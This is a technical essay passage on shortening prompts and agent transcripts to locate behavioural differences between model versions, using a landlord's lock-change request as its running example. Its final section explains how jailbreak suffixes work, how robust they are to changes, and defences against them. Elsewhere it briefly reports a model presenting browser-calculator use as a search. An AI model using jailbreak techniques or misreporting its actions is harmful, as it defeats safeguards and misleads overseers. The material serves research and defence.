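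Zhou, Liu and colleagues also varied how much of its own history the model could see. With 150 attempts in total, three sessions worked better than one long session or 150 single-attempt sessions. A model that starts afresh on every attempt repeats edits that have already failed, while one that never starts afresh gets stuck on its early ideas. A prompt rewriter should probably also see its recent failures and start afresh occasionally.

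These tools don't need a filter for meaning, because a compiler developer can use any small program that triggers the bug, even if it computes something different from the original. But someone studying why the new version declined the landlord's request needs a short prompt that still makes that request.

### Why every proposal needs a test

Models are bad at identifying small changes to a text that would alter their answers, so asking them is simpler than testing changes but unreliable. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a person of a given age and education earns over $50,000. They collected each model's answers for every combination of age and education, so they knew the smallest change that would reverse any answer. When they asked the models for a change that would reverse an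 answer, 97% of the suggestions worked on the income question, but they were usually much larger than necessary. When they asked for the smallest such change, only 36% worked.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten open models could edit film reviews and pairs of sentences to reverse their own classifications. Each doubling in model size was associated with a 12-point rise in the percentage of edits that worked. Having a model first name the words behind its decision made its edits smaller and closer to the evidence that people had marked, but fewer of them worked. A model's account of why it declined a prompt can therefore suggest what to try, but the oracle still has to check each rewrite.

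A language model can also write a program that shortens the input, rather than writing the shorter text itself. In ReduceFix, a tool presented in *Input Reduction Enhanced LLM-based Program Repair* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2025), the model reads the description of a programming task and writes a script that runs ddmin on inputs in that task's format. The script keeps a shorter input if a faulty program and a correct one still give different outputs for it, much as a differential oracle compares the outputs of two model versions.

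The scripts succeeded for 95% of 200 faulty programs, compared with 40% when the same model was asked to write a shorter input directly. The lower rate doesn't show that a rewriting loop would do badly, because the model had only one attempt and more than half of the inputs were larger than a megabyte. The scripts also cost less, at $0.017 for all 20 tasks compared with $0.632, because the model didn't have to read the long inputs. A script like this could suit a long prompt with a regular format, such as a table of transactions. It would add little for the landlord's eight sentences, which ddmin can already handle.

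### What replaces 1-minimality?

A reducer can try every single-word deletion from a 13-word sentence, since there are only 13, but it can't try every possible rewrite. If a rewriting loop fails to shorten the prompt, that shows only that a particular model, with particular instructions, made some number of proposals and none of them passed.

That number needs to be fairly large. Suppose each proposal has an independent 45% chance of being shorter and passing both the filter and the oracle. Five in a row would still fail about one time in twenty, since 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05. Thirty in a row would fail equally often if the chance were 9.5%, since 0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05. So 30 failures are reasonable evidence that this rewriter seldom finds anything shorter that passes, but they aren't evidence of what another rewriter would find.

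Results can also vary between runs with the same rewriter. In five runs of LPR on one Rust program, the average result was 414 tokens, with a standard deviation of 274. Averages over many programs vary less. When Zhou, Liu and colleagues tried three models in PROJ, the averages on C programs were 80, 77 and 70 tokens. A developer with a single prompt can't rely on an average, so they should run the loop several times and record which rewriter produced each result.

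Trying deletions on the rewritten prompt restores part of the guarantee. The landlord's 13-word sentence has two clauses that the reducer could remove, "his rent is late" and "I'm changing the locks". If two more tests show that removing either one makes the difference disappear, the sentence is 1-minimal with those clauses as units. This guarantee covers only the new wording, so a different rewrite might still be shorter.

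### How can a rewrite go wrong?

A rewriter may make the landlord's request sound milder or harsher than it was. Milder wording usually does little damage. If the rewrite asks for a letter "about his late rent and the locks", both versions write it, so the oracle rejects the proposal and only the calls are wasted. Harsher wording is more dangerous because the oracle can accept it. "Tell my tenant I'm changing the locks because his rent is late" states a motive that the landlord only implied, which might make the new version even more likely to decline. The oracle would accept this rewrite, and the final prompt would contain a more explicit threat than the landlord wrote.

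This is another form of slippage. It can build up over several rounds because wording that widens the gap between the versions is more likely to pass, so the filter should compare each proposal with the original prompt rather than with the previous round's result.

A rewriter can also remove the detail that caused the difference. ReduceFix had this problem on a task about networks of numbered points. The faulty program lost track of some points with very large numbers, but the script renumbered the remaining points from 1, so the failure disappeared and the input stayed at its full length. Yang and colleagues solved this by repeating the test right after renumbering and restoring the old numbers if the failure had disappeared.

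Language models tend to correct spelling and smooth out odd phrasing when they rewrite text. If the new version declined only because the landlord had typed "LOCKS" in capitals, and every rewrite removed the capitals, every rewrite would fail the oracle. The loop would stop with the prompt unchanged, although deletion could still shorten it. Repeated failures also suggest that the wording matters more than the request.

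Finally, the rewriter may refuse to shorten a request that it would refuse to carry out, or it may write the letter instead of shortening the prompt. The filter has to recognize refusals in particular, because they are short and the oracle tests short proposals first. If the rewriter keeps refusing, the old version of the model is an obvious substitute, since it wrote the letter.

### How well can a program check meaning?

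A common way to check that a rewrite keeps the original's meaning is to compare their embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes for a text, and texts with similar meanings should have similar lists. But small, important changes to a text barely affect the numbers. Huang, He and colleagues (2022) report in *AEON* that "reject" and "accept" have a similarity of 0.846 in one widely used model, on a scale where identical embeddings score 1. "Tom" and "Jack" score 0.978. In longer texts, changing one word affects the embedding even less.

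Huang and colleagues studied tools that test language software by replacing words in a text, on the assumption that the correct answer stays the same. Three people rated each of 500 altered texts that had apparently exposed an error. In 44% of them, the alteration had changed the correct answer, so the software had made no mistake. Only 15% of the texts both kept their meaning and read naturally. A prompt reducer carries a similar risk, because it also searches through many altered texts and keeps the ones that produce a particular outcome.

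AEON estimates whether an edited text has kept its meaning. It compares the whole texts and also a few words on either side of each change, so that a single altered word counts for more. It agreed with people better than the ten other measures tested. Given one text that people judged to have kept its meaning and one that hadn't, AEON ranked them correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Filtering with AEON lowered the share of false alarms from 44% to 26%.

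AEON can't be applied directly to shortened prompts. It compares words at the same positions in both texts, which works when one word replaces another but not when a rewrite shifts every word after the first cut. Comparing whole texts is also unsuitable, because a shortened prompt is supposed to omit details such as the bakery and the page limit.

Embeddings are still a weak check in more recent work. In a study by Kalyvas and colleagues, models edited film reviews to turn praise into criticism or the reverse, but the embeddings of the edited reviews stayed close to those of the originals.

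An entailment check, which tests whether one text follows from another, as in the SNLI task, seems better suited here. Everything in the short prompt should follow from the original, but the original may contain more. "I will change the locks" doesn't follow from "I will change the locks if the court allows it", so the check should catch the lost condition. It should also catch the added "because". Since a request isn't true or false, the program would first have to turn it into a statement, such as "The user wants a letter saying that he will change the locks."

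Entailment models make mistakes too. The SNLI networks that Feng and colleagues tested in 2018 often made the same prediction after nearly all of the second sentence was removed. A current language model would probably make fewer mistakes, but a search that tries many rewrites may still find one that the model gets wrong. People can't read every proposal, but they can read the few that pass the oracle, and they should read at least the final prompt.

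Fluency is less of a concern, since language models seldom write broken sentences. AEON scores fluency by hiding each word in turn and measuring how well a language model predicts the hidden word. These scores matched human judgments less well than AEON's scores for meaning did, and they ranked texts correctly about 63% of the time.

### Looking for the smallest change instead

A related method keeps the text at about its full length and changes as little of it as possible to get a different output. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) describes a program that does this for classifiers. The program blanks out the words that most influence the classifier's output, and a second model fills the gaps with words that suit a different answer. The program searches for the smallest share of words it can blank out and still change the output.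 It succeeded for 92% to 100% of texts in three tasks, changing 17% to 34% of the words on average.

In one film review, the program changed a few words, including the rating from 7/10 to 4/10. The classifier then classified the review as negative, although the text was still full of praise. Ratings were among the words the program changed unusually often across 902 reviews with small edits, so the classifier had evidently learned to rely on them.

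For two model versions, the aim would be to remove the difference in their behavior. Changing "locks" to "lightbulbs" in the landlord's 19 words should do that, since both versions would then write the letter. The substitution is better evidence about the word "locks" than deletion would be, because deletion leaves "I will change the on Friday", which the versions might treat alike just because it makes no sense.

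There are usually several such edits. When people edited film reviews for the same purpose, MiCE had changed only about 30% of the words they changed. Ideally, Ross and colleagues would count an edit as minimal only if no part of it is enough to change the output by itself, but their search doesn't guarantee this. Delta debugging could provide a weaker guarantee by treating each changed word as a unit and restoring the original words when the output stays changed without the edits to them. Zeller's 1999 program did much the same with changes to code.

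The published method requires too many model calls to be practical for comparing chat models. After the first round, each round of edits needed 180 runs of the classifier. With ten replies per test, that would be 1,800 calls. The method also needs access to the model's weights to find the influential words. A developer could instead have a language model suggest a few one-word replacements for the shortened prompt and test only those.

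### Three short versions of the landlord's prompt

The next table compares sentence deletion with two ways of shortening its result further, word deletion and rewriting. The call counts assume ten replies per test and no early stopping. The count for word deletion also assumes that the four words that matter are "rent", "late", "change" and "locks", in which case ddmin needs 53 more tests to get from 19 words to those four. The count for rewriting includes a successful round like the one above, a second round in which all five proposals fail (three of them at the oracle), and the two clause deletions.

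| | Sentences only | Sentences, then rewriting | Sentences, then words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | My tenant's rent is five weeks late. The letter should say that I will change the locks on Friday. | Write to my tenant: his rent is late and I'm changing the locks. | rent late change locks |
| Length | 19 words | 13 words | 4 words |
| Grammar | correct | correct | broken |
| Request | clear, though the request for a letter is only implied | clear, without the five weeks and Friday | a reader has to guess it |
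| Calls | 180 | about 260 | 710 |
| Guarantee | no single sentence can go | neither clause can go, and five further proposals failed | no single word can go |

Continuing to rewrite until 30 proposals in a row fail would add about 180 calls, for a total of roughly 440. That is still fewer than word deletion takes, and the result is a sentence that a user might write.

Sentence deletion should still come first. It keeps the landlord's own words, so it can't add a motive or correct a spelling. It also shortens the text, so the rewriter has less to distort and the filter has less to compare. LPR and PROJ begin with deletion too, mainly because it quickly shrinks a large program to a size that a language model can handle.

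Rewriting is worth adding when the sentences left after deletion are long or awkward, or when the trigger is spread across several of them. If no rewrite passes, the sentence-level result is the final one. If a rewrite passes, readers can compare it with the sentence-level result to see what the rewriter changed.

Word deletion is most useful at the end, on a copy of the prompt, because the remaining words suggest which ones to examine. If "Friday" had remained, the developer could change it to "Monday" in the full sentence, or remove the date, and test whether the new version still declines.

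## How can an agent's transcript be shortened?

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools to open files, run programs or place bookings. Its transcript records every message, tool call and result. If a new version behaves differently late in a run, the text to shorten is everything the model had read by then. A long run can exceed 100,000 tokens (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026, *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*), and most of them are irrelevant to any given failure.

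Suppose the landlord now uses an agent. He writes, "Flat 2 is behind with the rent again. Please do what notes.txt says." The old version finishes the job in 12 steps:

| Step | Call | Result | Uses something from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the insurance folder | 140 file names | |
| 2 | Open notes.txt | 90 lines, including "If accounts.csv shows four weeks unpaid, change the locks" | the request |
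| 3 | Open accounts.csv | 400 rows, which put flat 2 five weeks behind | step 2 |
| 4 | Open the policy for flat 2 | 300 lines | step 1 |
| 5 | Search for locksmiths | 25 numbered firms | |
| 6 | Read reviews of firm 17 | 40 reviews | step 5 |
| 7 | Ask firm 17 for free times | 8 times, including Friday at 10 | step 5 |
| 8 | Look up the bakery's opening hours | 7 lines | |
| 9 | Book firm 17 for Friday at 10 | a confirmation | steps 5 and 7 |
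| 10–12 | Email the tenant, update the calendar, report back | | step 9 |

When a developer gives the new version the first eight steps, it declines to book the locksmith. The developer wants to know which of those steps affect that decision.

### Steps that have to go together

A reducer can delete most sentences of a prompt one at a time, but the parts of a transcript depend on each other. A tool result answers a call, so neither makes sense alone, and providers' interfaces generally reject a history with only one of them. Later steps also use what earlier steps found. Without step 5, the agent asks firm 17 for its free times although nothing has mentioned that firm. The run also changed things outside the transcript, so the locksmith stays booked even if step 9 is deleted.

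The reducer therefore needs different units. It can treat a user's message as one unit, and a tool call, its result and any remark the agent made when calling the tool as another. It can also treat each block of a long result, such as a paragraph or a table row, as a unit.

It then needs a rule for which other steps to delete along with a given step *u*. Let *D*(*u*) be the set containing *u* and every later step that uses something available only from steps already in the set. Among the landlord's first eight steps, *D*(1) is {1, 4}, *D*(2) is {2, 3} and *D*(5) is {5, 6, 7}. Every other step can be deleted alone. Hierarchical delta debugging does something similar when it deletes a function together with the statements inside it. The guarantee at the end becomes that no remaining step can be deleted together with the steps that depend on it.

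A program can find most of these links by searching later calls for names and numbers that first appear in an earlier result. It will miss looser references, such as a remark at step 5 that the agent is following the notes. A missed link can do more harm than wasting a test. If the reducer deletes the notes but keeps the remark, one version may stop to ask about the missing notes while the other carries on, and the reducer would then be measuring how the versions handle the gap instead of the original difference.

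### One next step, or the rest of the run?

A frozen test keeps the history fixed and has each version write only the next step. The formula for the differential oracle stays the same, except that the shortened history replaces the prompt. The test runs no tools, so it changes nothing outside the transcript, and each sample requires only one reply.

A live test restores the files, accounts and other outside state to how they were after a chosen step. Each version of the model then continues from that step to the end, and the oracle compares the outcomes, such as whether a locksmith is coming on Friday.

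Frozen and live tests can give different results. If the new version declines at step 9 but makes the booking at step 10 after checking the notes again, the frozen test shows a difference and the live test doesn't. A frozen test measures how each version reacts to one exact situation, even one the new version would never have reached, while a live test measures what the user would end up with. The live test requires many more replies, and the environment has to be restored.

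*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a compromise called *mock replay*, which runs a new model through an old investigation with the recorded tool results and compares its conclusions with the original ones at each step. This needs no live systems, but it fails when the new version makes a call that isn't in the record. For example, if it requests firm 12's free times instead of firm 17's, there is no recorded result to return.

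OpenAI has used frozen tests on a large scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) worked with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They cut off each sampled conversation after a user message, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies. They used the resulting rates as forecasts and compared them with the real rates after release. Where a rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast direction was correct 84% of the time. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns instead of one didn't improve the estimates much.

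These are rates over many conversations, so we can infer little from them about any single one. But the same replays would turn up individual conversations on which two versions differ, which a reducer needs as starting points. People outside the company can use public conversations. OpenAI tried the method on WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues used it to predict which of two models would do better, and were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

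Williams and colleagues had a second language model simulate the agent's tools, since an unreleased model might do damage on real systems. They tested this on about 120,000 runs of OpenAI's internal coding agents. A judging model received a real and a simulated ending of the same run and had to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator had access to the original run, the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool results, and read-only copies of network services. However, GPT-5.4 was both simulator and judge, so the simulation may still contain flaws that GPT-5.4 doesn't detect.

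### Reading a history that another version wrote

In a frozen test of the landlord's run, the new version reads eight steps that the old version wrote. The new version might have worded its remarks differently or looked things up in another order, so the difference at step 9 could come from the unfamiliar history rather than from the locks.

Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, measured this effect with nine models. Model *A* wrote every reply in a conversation except the last, and model *B* wrote the last one. They compared its score *s* with the score when *B* had written the whole conversation:

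δ = *s*(*A* then *B*) − *s*(*B* throughout)

One of the two tests adds instructions at every turn and checks whether the last reply obeys all of them. Switching models changed the success rate by between −8 and +13 percentage points. Of the 72 pairs of different models, 18 showed a significant effect at the 95% level, compared with about four expected by chance.

On the other test, which asks questions about a passage, switching among the GPT-5 models made almost no difference. Khraishi and colleagues suggest that models in the same family share conventions. The result of their instruction test doesn't fit that suggestion well, since GPT-5-nano gained about ten points when it took over from GPT-5-mini or GPT-5.2.

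The pair closest to an ordinary update is Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash. When the newer model took over the older one's conversations, its score changed by −1.5 points on the questions and +1.0 on the instructions, neither significant at the 95% level. When the older model took over the newer one's conversations, it gained 8.6 points on the instructions. The first result is mildly reassuring, though it comes from only one pair, because a frozen test usually has the new version read the old one's history.

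The OpenAI study found something similar. Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's replies in conversations from GPT-5.2's time with its replies in conversations from its own. If using the older conversations had been the only source of error, their worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Differences between the test set-up and the real product caused larger errors. They had forecast that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 cases, but the real figure was 35.2. For an agent, matching the test tools to the real ones may matter more than which model wrote the history.

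Models can also detect that a history isn't theirs. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found that some models deny having written earlier turns that came from another model, even in harmless coding transcripts. Part of the effect came from hidden formatting tags that the test software added when it reloaded the messages, so a replay should reproduce the original format.

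Khraishi and colleagues' baseline also works as a control here. The developer lets the new version do the landlord's task from the start, stops it when it is about to book, and measures how often it declines. If the new version declines 80% of the time on the old version's history, a rate of 75% on its own history means the mismatch explains little of the difference, while a rate of 10% means it explains most of it. The new version might also stop as soon as it reads the notes and never reach the booking, in which case the difference starts earlier than it appeared to in the frozen test.

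Deleting steps makes the problem worse, because neither version would have written a history with steps missing. It helps to compare the gap between the versions on the shortened history with the gap on the full one, and to be suspicious if it has grown.

### Restoring the world around the agent

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that records an agent's run at every model call, tool call and choice of route, which are the points where a second run could go differently. The developer later picks some of these points to run again, and the tool returns the recorded output at the rest. Chawla and Koul call this cut-point replay.

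Chawla and Koul built cut-point replay to test repairs to an agent's code. In one of their six cases, an agent that should trade about $1,000 worth of shares sells 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The replay returns the recorded model output, runs the repaired trading tool for real, and checks that the tool now blocks the order. To see what such tests can detect, Chawla and Koul made 192 slightly altered copies of the repaired tools. Cut-point replay flagged 51 of them. Replay with every point recorded flagged none, because the tools never ran. None of the 141 copies that cut-point replay missed let the unsafe action through. In 110 of those, the change made no difference on the recorded input, so no test built from these recordings could have flagged them.

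To compare model versions, a developer would do the reverse and run the model while the tools return recorded results. Chronicle raises an error if an agent reaches a recorded point more or fewer times than before, so it would catch a new version that asks the locksmith twice. It doesn't detect when the same calls are made in a different order. The study's six agents had only three steps each and used a scripted stand-in for the model, so the results can't show how often a real new version would make only the recorded calls.

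A fully live test has to rebuild the state itself. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this for agents that repair software in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. They started from a clean copy of the files, reran the recorded commands in order, and compared each output and each set of changed files with the record. They discarded a run at the first mismatch. They rebuilt 70 of 94 runs this way, and the others had printed values that change each time the commands run.

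Those agents had no network access, which made the job easier. A developer can't restore a locksmith's bookings to how they stood last Tuesday, so a live test of the landlord's run would need simulated tools or a test copy of the booking system.

### Why the visible mistake is a poor place to cut

It is tempting to read the transcript, or have a language model read it, and keep only the part around the step that looks wrong. Shen and colleagues tested whether such steps are where a run actually goes wrong. They ran an agent eight times on each of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs with tests that check the repair. From tasks that the agent solved between two and six times, they took 47 failed runs and restarted the agent many times from points along each one. This gave an estimate of

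*V*(*hₜ*) = the probability of success if the agent continues from the history *hₜ*

after *t* steps, with whatever number of steps it had left. The damage done at step *t* is then *V*(*hₜ*₋₁) − *V*(*hₜ*). Each run needed 331 restarts on average.

Four language models also read the runs and marked the first mistake in each. At 107 of the 162 steps they marked, or 66%, the agent's chance of success didn't drop. Only seven of their 188 answers named the step with the largest drop. The two newest models marked a mistake in eight of ten runs that had succeeded. With a second, weaker agent, 63% of the marked steps had no drop.

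The largest drop in success rate usually came early, about a quarter of the way through the run, and often followed an ordinary action such as reading a file. In one run, the agent searched for files at step 6 and turned to the wrong part of the program. Of 32 restarts from before that step, 9 succeeded, compared with none of 32 from after it.

Some of the marked steps had as few as 16 restarts on either side, so a small drop could have gone unnoticed, though a large one probably would not have.

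Wang, Xie and Huo (2026), in *TrajAudit*, report a result that seems to contradict this. Software developers marked the earliest decisive error in 102 failed coding runs. For a sample of 30, they replaced the marked step with a corrected one and let the agent continue, and all 30 runs succeeded. But a correct diagnosis from an expert might rescue a run at many steps. The experiment shows that the runs could still be saved at the marked step, but not that they went wrong there.

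In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) automated this kind of repair for teams of agents. A language model divides the record of a failed run into attempts, each starting with a new plan. For each attempt, it suggests what went wrong and edits a plan or an instruction to fix it. The program then restores the state at the edited step and reruns the team from there three times. The edited attempts succeeded 18% of the time on two harder sets of tasks, 28% on an easier set and 49% on maths problems.

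The suggested causes were harder to confirm. On the two harder sets, 58% and 67% remained inconclusive, often because the agents hadn't carried out the edited instruction. For example, one agent had no tool for jumping to the bottom of a web page. Ma and colleagues also found that several different edits could repair the same run, so a failure may not come from a single step.

The researchers had to collect their own failed runs because published logs contain only the messages, not the state needed to restart a run. Anyone who may want to run live tests later should save the state at each step while recording.

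When two versions behave differently, testing every prefix of the transcript (the first step, the first two steps, and so on) is simpler than guessing where to cut. This takes one frozen test per step, and the developer doesn't have to decide which step was the mistake. A *DoVer*-style edit is useful afterwards. If changing "change the locks" to "write to him" in the notes makes both versions continue alike, that line probably matters.

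### Shortening long tool outputs

Most of a coding transcript is tool output, which made up 75% of the text in the 102 runs that Wang, Xie and Huo studied. The runs averaged 52 steps. Their program, TrajAudit, replaces each output with a short placeholder unless it contains a code change or a word such as "error" or "exception". The model that diagnoses the failure can open any placeholder to read the original. TrajAudit identified the exact step the developers had marked in 52.0% of runs, compared with 30.4% for the best earlier methods. Without the placeholders, its accuracy fell to 38.2%.

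A list of error words is better suited to crashes than to refusals. The line about the locks and the rows about the unpaid rent contain none of these words, so TrajAudit's rule would hide both. *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction* (2025) instead uses a language model to pick out the useless and redundant parts, because fixed rules can't cover variations such as the different log format of every software project. A reducer could use either method to choose what to try removing, then use the oracle to check each removal. Both versions would also read any placeholder that replaces removed text, so the test has to include it.

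Cutting a tool output can also change the facts. If the reducer deletes the row for last week's part payment from the landlord's accounts, the tenant appears to owe more than he does. The new version may then decline more often, and the oracle will accept the cut. For a table of payments, it is safer to keep or delete all the rows about one flat together.

### The landlord's run, stage by stage

None of these tools shortens a transcript by repeated deletion while comparing two versions. *TRIM* (2026) includes a form of delta debugging, but applies it to the code changes an agent produced. The locksmith example therefore has to be invented. It uses frozen tests with five replies from each version, and a cut passes only if the old version books the locksmith and the new one declines.

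**Finding the earliest cut.** The reducer immediately removes steps 9 to 12, because step 9 is the old version's own answer to the situation being tested. It then tests the history after zero steps, one step, and so on up to eight. Only the tests after seven and eight steps pass, so the reducer keeps the first seven steps. With seven steps, the old version books straight away without checking the bakery's opening hours. With six, the test fails because both versions ask the locksmith for free times.

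**Removing dependent steps.** It next tries deleting each step together with its dependents:

| Delete | Do the versions still differ? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | yes | the insurance policy is irrelevant |
| 2 and 3 | no | both versions open notes.txt |
| 3 | no | both open accounts.csv |
| 5, 6 and 7 | no | both search for a locksmith |
| 6 | yes | the reviews are irrelevant |
| 7 | no | both ask for free times |

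Because step 6 is now gone, the reducer retries the three deletions that failed earlier, and they fail again. After nine tests in total, steps 2, 3, 5 and 7 remain.

**Shortening the results.** For each of the four results, the reducer makes one guess at what to keep: the line of the notes that names accounts.csv, the 14 rows about flat 2, the entry for firm 17, and the Friday appointment. All four guesses pass. If one had failed, the reducer could have run ddmin on the lines of that result.

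| After this stage | Steps left | Lines of tool output | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| History before step 9 | 8 | 1,010 | |
| Earliest cut | 7 | 1,003 | 9 |
| Dependent steps removed | 4 | 523 | 9 |
| Outputs shortened | 4 | 17 | 4 |

The 22 tests take 220 replies. A person can read the 17 lines in a minute and see a rule about changing the locks, a tenant who is five weeks behind on rent, and a locksmith who is free on Friday.

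Steps 5 and 7 could mislead that reader, though. A list of locksmiths contains nothing objectionable. These steps remain in the transcript because a frozen test compares only the next action, and without them both versions would next look for a locksmith. To check this, the developer can start from steps 2 and 3 alone and let each version continue, using the recorded results for the search and the free times. If the old version still ends with a booking and the new one declines, steps 5 and 7 only brought the run to the point of booking. This check takes three replies per sample instead of one.

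The developer could go further and start from the request alone, with working tools and the original files. The difference would probably appear again, but the relevant text would be just as long and would now be in notes.txt and accounts.csv, so the reducer would have to cut those files.

### Differences that build up over many steps

These methods rely on the two versions diverging at a single step, which may not be true of many differences between agents. Shen and colleagues called a failure a cliff if a single step accounted for at least half of the lost chance of success, and erosion otherwise. Of the 47 failures they classified, 17 were cliffs and 30 were erosion. When they simulated their own search on the measured curves, it found the exact step with the largest drop only 28% of the time, partly because an eroding run has several small drops of similar size. These are failures of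 one agent, and nobody seems to have made the same count for differences between versions.

Suppose a task takes 50 steps, and the old version gets each step right 99% of the time and the new version 98%. The old version finishes without an error in 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61% of runs and the new one in 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%. Users would notice that difference, but at any single step the versions differ by only one percentage point, and detecting a gap that small four times out of five would take about 2,300 replies from each version. A reducer that samples five replies per version would either reject every cut or accept one by luck.

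Shortening a transcript can also remove the cause of the difference. If the new version loses track of an instruction after 100,000 tokens of tool output, a 17-line history won't reproduce the failure. It also won't reproduce a failure where the agent runs out of steps because it works more slowly. If the new version tends not to open the notes, a frozen history that already contains them hides the difference. To detect these differences, a developer has to compare the outcomes of many complete runs.

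## What has the reduction of jailbreak prompts shown?

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. If the landlord added a paragraph to his prompt and the new version wrote the letter after all, the longer prompt would be a jailbreak. Most research on jailbreaks aims to defend against them, and some of it looks for the part of the prompt that makes a jailbreak work.

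Jailbreaks are a good test case for prompt reduction because success is easy to define. The model either gives the harmful answer or doesn't. Many jailbreaks also contain text with no evident meaning. A search program produces this text by adding a string of characters, called a suffix, to a harmful request and changing it until the model complies. Other jailbreaks are readable prose, such as a role-play scenario around the request.

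A reducer should count a prompt as successful only if the model answers the harmful request. If any reply other than a refusal counted, the reducer could delete the request and keep a harmless remainder that any model would answer. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *SmoothLLM* that a model often responded to heavily garbled prompts by calling them a series of unrelated words, and that several automatic judges wrongly counted this reply as a successful jailbreak.

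### Hard to shorten, easy to break

Most tokens in a machine-optimized suffix contribute to its effect. *Mask-GCG* (2025) could prune only 1.5% to 7.5% of them on average, depending on the search program and suffix length, and no more than 10.5% for any one model. Such a suffix is therefore already close to minimal by ddmin's standard.

Small random changes to a suffix also make it much less effective. In tests by Robey and colleagues, suffixes got the open model Vicuna to comply with 98% of harmful requests and Llama 2 with 51%. Randomly changing 5% of a suffix's characters usually cut its success rate by at least half. Changing 10%, or about ten characters, brought it below 1% for some kinds of change, though the paper is inconsistent about which kinds. Their defence sends several randomly altered copies of each prompt to the model and follows the majority of the replies.

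To calculate how well this defence should work, Robey and colleagues assumed that a suffix always fails once some fixed number of characters has changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on small versions of the same two models and found a gradual decline instead. For suffixes on Llama 2, with *k* randomly chosen characters replaced, the success rate was roughly

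0.292 *e*^(−0.376*k*) + 0.013

This gives 21% after one change, 4% after six and 2% after ten.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra attribute the curve to a small set of critical characters. If each random change hits a critical character with probability *p*, the suffix survives *k* changes with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The fitted curve then implies 1 − *p* = *e*^(−0.376) ≈ 0.69, so about 31% of the characters are critical. That is a sizable share, but still far smaller than *Mask-GCG* would suggest. The different tests may account for some of the gap. *Mask-GCG* restores a token if removing it worsens the suffix's score on the search program's objective, even if the model might still have complied, so it can keep tokens that improve the odds of compliance but aren't essential.

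Rewording a prompt should also break a suffix. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT paraphrase prompts before passing them to the target model. They reasoned that a paraphrase keeps the meaning of a natural instruction but seldom reproduces an exact string of meaningless tokens. They found the defence promising, although paraphrasing can also worsen replies to ordinary prompts.

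Jain and colleagues also tried a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. They set the limit at the highest perplexity among plain harmful requests. The filter caught at least 99% of the prompts with suffixes on all five models tested, but it also flagged about 6% of ordinary prompts. A prompt reducer could use the same score to flag reduced prompts that few users would write, such as "rent late change locks".

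Readable jailbreaks are more likely than unreadable ones to still work after small changes, because a few wrong characters leave the meaning intact. Kumarappan and Mehrotra found that the success rate of readable jailbreaks generally fell more slowly as more characters were changed, and levelled off higher. The SmoothLLM defence only halved this rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, though it cut it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5.

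So a text can be nearly irreducible and still depend on its exact characters. A 1-minimal text stops working when any one piece is removed, and this is as true of the landlord's two sentences as of a suffix. But someone can reword the landlord's request to test whether the versions still differ, while a meaningless suffix has no other wording. The suffix's minimality shows that this particular string needs nearly all of its parts, but gives very little evidence of what the model is reacting to.

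### Locating the influential words

A defender who has the model's weights can look for the important words without deleting anything. Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Token Highlighter*, start from the observation that many jailbreaks work by getting the model to begin its reply with an agreement to help. They take one fixed sentence of agreement, *y*, and score each token of the prompt by

influence(*xᵢ*) = ‖∇_{*xᵢ*} log *P*(*y* | *x*)‖

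Here *xᵢ* is the list of numbers that represents the token at the model's input. The score measures how strongly a small change to those numbers would affect the probability of *y*. Before the model replies, the method shrinks the numbers for the highest-scoring quarter of the tokens. On Vicuna, it shrinks them to 30% of their original size.

On Vicuna, this lowered the average success rate of six kinds of jailbreak from 73.0% to 14.2%, compared with 24.3% for the best earlier defence. Shrinking randomly chosen tokens worked less well, so the scores carry information about the jailbreak. On Llama 2, which is harder to jailbreak, all the defences brought the rate close to zero.

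Hu and colleagues looked at three jailbreaks in detail. With a machine-optimized suffix, every highlighted token was inside the suffix. In readable jailbreaks, the highlighted words showed the strategy, such as giving the model a role to play or telling it how to begin its reply. In ordinary questions and plain harmful requests, the method instead highlighted words and punctuation such as "How", "Please" and "?". These make a text a request, so they affect whether a model agrees to help, but they don't explain why it would agree to one request and refuse another.

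The method always selects a quarter of the tokens and never checks whether fewer would be enough, so it ranks words but doesn't reduce the prompt. A reducer could use the ranking to decide what to delete first. It would need to recompute the scores after each deletion, because Feng and colleagues found that deleting one word can completely change scores like these.

### The smallest change inside the model

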